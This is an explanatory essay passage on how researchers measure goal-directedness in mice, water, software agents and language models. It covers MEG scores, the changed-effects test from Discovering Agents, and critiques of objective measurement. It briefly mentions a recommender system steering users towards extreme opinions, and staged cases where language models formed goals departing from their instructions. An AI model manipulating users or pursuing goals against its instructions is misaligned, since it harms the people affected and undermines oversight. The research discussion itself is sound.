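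The researchers then enlarged the goal, which made the task easier, and measured agents that played perfectly. The score for the real reward was 37.8 when the goal was one square long. It fell to 16.8 and 18.9 at lengths of three and four, because an agent is more likely to reach a large goal by accident. The score for the best-fitting goal stayed between 32 and 36, because the agents always went to the nearest goal squares. An observer who relied on that score would conclude that the agents' goal was only those squares, although their programmers had rewarded them for reaching any of the goal squares. Scheffler's question about the mouse and the bird arises here too, but in this case the programmers know the answer.

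### Changing the effects of an action

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue in *Discovering Agents* that observed behaviour can mislead. Their example is a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. The rock stops the water as well as if that were its purpose, but it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. They propose that an agent is a system that would behave differently if its actions had different effects, which is a version of the idea that an agent acts because of the result.

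In another example, a mouse on ice moves the way it chooses 75% of the time and slips the other way 25%. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so the mouse gets it with a probability of 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70% if it chooses right, and 30% if it chooses left. If the experimenter changes the ice so that the mouse slips 75% of the time, these probabilities swap. A mouse that wants cheese will then choose left, once it has had enough trials to learn about the ice.

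More experiments of this kind can distinguish the mouse's end from its means. Suppose the experimenter hands out cheese regardless of where the mouse is standing. The mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, so it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese. Such experiments can answer Scheffler's question, but only if the experimenter has thought of the right candidate ends. If the experimenter leaves the cheese out of the model, the procedure identifies the mouse's position as its end.

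Kenton and colleagues' test is more lenient than Dickinson's requirement that an animal be sensitive to the connection between its action and the outcome. It requires only some change to which the animal can respond. Hershberger's chicks never learned to walk away from food to reach it, but they might pass this test if they changed direction when he put the food at the other end of the alley.

Kenton and colleagues do not count a thermostat alone as an agent, because if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still switch the cooler on when the room was cold. But its designers would have wired it differently had they known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent. They say much the same about programs that learn by reward. The training process would produce a different program if actions had different effects,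 but once training ends, the program's rule is fixed and generally will not adapt.

If an agent must be able to adapt when its actions have different effects, the Go network is not an agent, because it chooses its moves by a fixed rule. *Agents and Devices* classifies it as one. A chess program that searches does meet the requirement, because it will look for different moves as soon as someone enters new rules. The simple homing torpedo can't adapt if its wires are swapped, so it would count as an agent only together with its engineers. This is close to Richard Taylor's suspicion that the torpedo's goal belonged to the navy.

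The test can also show influence that a programmer has overlooked. Kenton and colleagues consider a system that recommends content. Such a system may push people towards extreme opinions, because these make their clicks easier to predict. To prevent this, other researchers had proposed rewarding the system for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of for actual clicks. But the programmers may have built that model from records of how people reacted to earlier recommendations. If people's opinions had responded differently to those recommendations, the model would have been different, and so would the system's later recommendations. By the changed-effects test, the system may still be influencing opinions in a goal-directed way.

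MacDermott and colleagues, two of whom also worked on *Discovering Agents*, criticise that paper's test for giving only a yes or no, and for leaving unclear which parts of a causal model count as the "mechanisms" that an experimenter may change. They admit that their own score has a weakness the test avoids. The score measures how well a goal predicts behaviour in the usual circumstances, where a false goal may predict as well as the true one, so only a change of circumstances would distinguish them.

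### Scores for water

Neither paper measures a river, so the following example is an inference from their definitions. Suppose a channel forks where the ground is equally likely to tilt left or right, and the water always takes the lower side. If an investigator treats the direction of flow as a decision and reaching the lower side as the target, the water scores 0.69, as high as the best mouse. If the target is instead the sea, and the tilt is unrelated to which branch leads there, the water scores 0.

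MEG gives water a high score because it compares "it wants the lower side" with a coin toss. The serious alternative is gravity, which predicts the flow equally well, but MEG doesn't include it. The agent-or-device calculation does include rival rules, but only those the observer lists, as in the puck example.

The changed-effects test seems to do better. If engineers swap where the two branches lead, the water's direction does not change, as with the stream that splits at a boulder. But suppose the investigator includes only two variables, the direction of flow and the height of the water a metre further on. Raising the left branch changes the effect of going left, and the water goes right instead. If both branches have the same height, changing it does not affect the water's direction. The mouse responded to the cheese in exactly this way. With these two variables, the procedure would identify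 the direction as a decision and the height as its end.

Adding another variable avoids this. If the investigator enters the slope at the fork and the height further on as separate variables, then changes the height while keeping the slope fixed, the water doesn't respond unless it backs up to the fork. So the test gives the right answer about water when the variables separate what pushes the water from what happens to it later. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of variables, and how finely they divide the world, can affect whether the procedure finds an agent. They also prove that it never finds an agent where there is none, but the proof assumes that only decisions respond to their effects in this way, so it can't be used to show that water isn't deciding.

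### Objective measurement

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude from difficulties of this kind that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Some of their examples concern goals that behaviour can't reveal. If a mouse searches for cheese in a grid that contains none, every path is equally good, so its search looks the same as wandering, and MEG scores both 0. The same happens if a black hole swallows the mouse whichever way it turns.

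They think these technical problems would be easy to solve, but that it is much harder to say precisely what a goal is. A mouse that runs to some cheese may want that piece or any piece, and it may want to eat it now or keep it for later. A tennis player may want to win, or to win by a certain margin. There is always a more detailed goal that fits the same behaviour, and changing the situation rules out some of these goals but leaves others.

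Having more than one agent creates a further problem. If two mice compete for the cheese, each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do. A mouse that sees its rival walk away from the cheese must work out whether the rival is bluffing or can't smell the cheese well. The causal diagram then contains loops, and the methods for handling them soon need far too much computation.

Rajcic and Søgaard also see a conflict in relying on Dennett. If we may attribute a goal whenever doing so yields good predictions, several attributions can be equally valid, as with Brown's and Jones's accounts of Ella. A score therefore describes how well a model fits a system, not a property the system has by itself.

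They mention, with some sympathy, the reply that such scores are useful tools even if they rest on rough assumptions. I think there is a stronger reply. Speed also depends on a choice, since a passenger sitting still on a train is moving relative to the track, but that does not make speed a matter of opinion. Once someone has chosen the decision, the target and the alternative hypothesis, anyone who calculates correctly will get the same score, and the mouse that flips a coin will never get 0.69 for the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues similarly say that a score measures the *evidence* that a set of variables provides about a system's goals, and that a lack of evidence need not mean a lack of goals, which also deals with the empty grid.

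There is no general rule for converting a MEG score from one set of variables to another, as there is for converting a speed relative to the train into a speed relative to the track. MacDermott and colleagues have proved one limited result of this kind, which is that if an action affects a distant target only through some nearer condition, the system is at least as goal-directed towards the nearer condition as towards the distant target. For example, an agent with a goal for next week must also appear to have one for tomorrow. Until there are more results like this, Rajcic and Søgaard are right that a score means little unless the investigator states what it was calculated from.

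### Where the agent ends

An investigator also has to decide what to count as the agent. Samengo (2017), in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, argues that whether a system has a goal depends on where an observer draws its boundary.

The argument starts from plasticity, meaning that many starting states lead to the same end state. This reduces the number of states the system might be in, and so lowers its entropy. But the basic laws of physics are reversible, so the information about where the system started can't disappear and must have gone outside the system.

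Samengo illustrates this with Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that guards a small door between two chambers of gas. The demon lets molecules pass only from right to left, until all the gas is on the left. Ten molecules can be distributed between the chambers in 1,024 ways at the start, but in only one way at the end. An observer who considers the gas alone can say that it "wants to shrink", and will predict its behaviour well. But the demon's memory now records where every molecule came from. If the observer includes the demon and its memory in the system, there are as many possible states at the end as at the start, and the system no longer has a goal.

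By this standard, almost any settling process can have a goal. The water in the U-tube reaches 20 cm from many starting levels, and the information about where it started is lost to the surroundings as heat from friction. An observer who ignores the heat could say that the water has a goal. Samengo accepts that any local fall in entropy is enough, but adds that observers don't attribute a purpose when the source of the order is obvious. That may explain how people talk about water, but by this standard the water still has a goal as much as the gas does.

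An observer can choose to study the gas without the demon, but that choice doesn't change what the gas does. If the demon props the door open, the gas won't gather on the left, wherever the observer draws the boundary around it.

The same problem of drawing boundaries arises in software. In one common design for a learning program, an "actor" selects actions and a "critic" estimates how much reward each action will bring. Kenton and colleagues find two agents in this program. The actor's goal is to choose actions that the critic rates highly, and the critic's goal is to make its estimates accurate. When the program is described with fewer variables, it is a single agent that seeks reward. Both descriptions are correct, but treating only the critic as an agent leads to the false conclusion that the program isn't trying to influence its surroundings.

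### Language models

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, are harder to measure than a mouse on a grid. MacDermott and colleagues warn that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it produces would not be very informative. Any system that follows a fixed rule is perfectly goal-directed towards its own actions if the investigator allows a wide enough range of goals. The goal being measured has to be something the text brings about.

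A model may fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't fully use the ability it has. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a method that Tom Everitt and colleagues proposed in 2025 to distinguish the two cases. Everitt's group first measures what a model can do in controlled conditions. They then work out how well it could perform a larger task with those abilities, and compare that with how well it actually does.

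In an invented example, two models each have to find the cheapest of 20 flights. Both look at six fares and pick the lowest, so each finds the cheapest flight 30% of the time, against 5% for a random choice. Tests show that one model could have checked all 20 fares and been right every time, while the other can't handle more than six. One simple measure divides a model's improvement over chance by the improvement it could have achieved.

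| Model | Success | Best possible with its abilities | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can check 20 fares | 30% | 100% | 25/95, or 26% |
| Can check 6 fares | 30% | 30% | 25/25, or 100% |

The less able model is doing everything it can to find the cheapest flight, while the more able one stops early. Rajcic and Søgaard think this approach could in theory deal with some of their own examples, such as a stone that supposedly craves cheese but can't move. The approach measures only how fully a model pursues the goal it is given, so it would not reveal a goal that nobody had thought of.

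Other researchers look for goals inside the program. In 2024 Dylan Xu and Juan-Pablo Rivera trained a classifier to recognise goal-directedness from a network's internal activity, using examples from different kinds of training. Rajcic and Søgaard object that different networks may pursue the same goal by different internal means, and that a goal may lie partly outside the system. For example, a mouse that has learned to look for something yellow may be looking for cheese without representing cheese.

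In one test, researchers trained up to 1,000 very simple networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained another program to tell from a network's internal numbers which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. This shows that a small network's goal can be hard to read from its numbers, but it is weak evidence that networks don't encode goals. A different program might have succeeded, and a network that only sorts points into two groups hardly has a goal in the sense that a chess program does.

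Researchers have also read the reasoning that language models write out as they work, and have reported cases in which a model formed a goal that departed from its instructions. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that these cases, which were staged, tell us much about ordinary use. They would rather put many agents into a realistic simulation and watch for features such as persistence over time. Researchers would then not have to specify every goal in advance, but they would still have to decide what the agents were persisting in.

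### A goal of one's own

A real mouse and a program that moves a mouse on a screen could both score 0.69 for reaching the cheese. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) argue in *A Matter of Time* that such systems can still differ in where their goals come from. A user or designer gives a hammer, a thermostat or an engine its purpose. An organism's purposes come from within because its parts maintain one another, as Mossio and Bich also hold. A flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all hold a steady pattern, but the standard for success or failure has a different origin in each.

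This identifies a difference that the scores don't measure. Food repairs and fuels the body that went looking for it, whereas the program runs just as well if it never reaches the cheese. López-Díaz and Gershenson treat this as one consideration among several, and don't claim that it alone separates every organism from every possible machine. It also explains where an animal's goals come from better than it explains what the animal is after at a given moment. A mouse, for example, will work for water sweetened with saccharin, although the saccharin gives it no energy.
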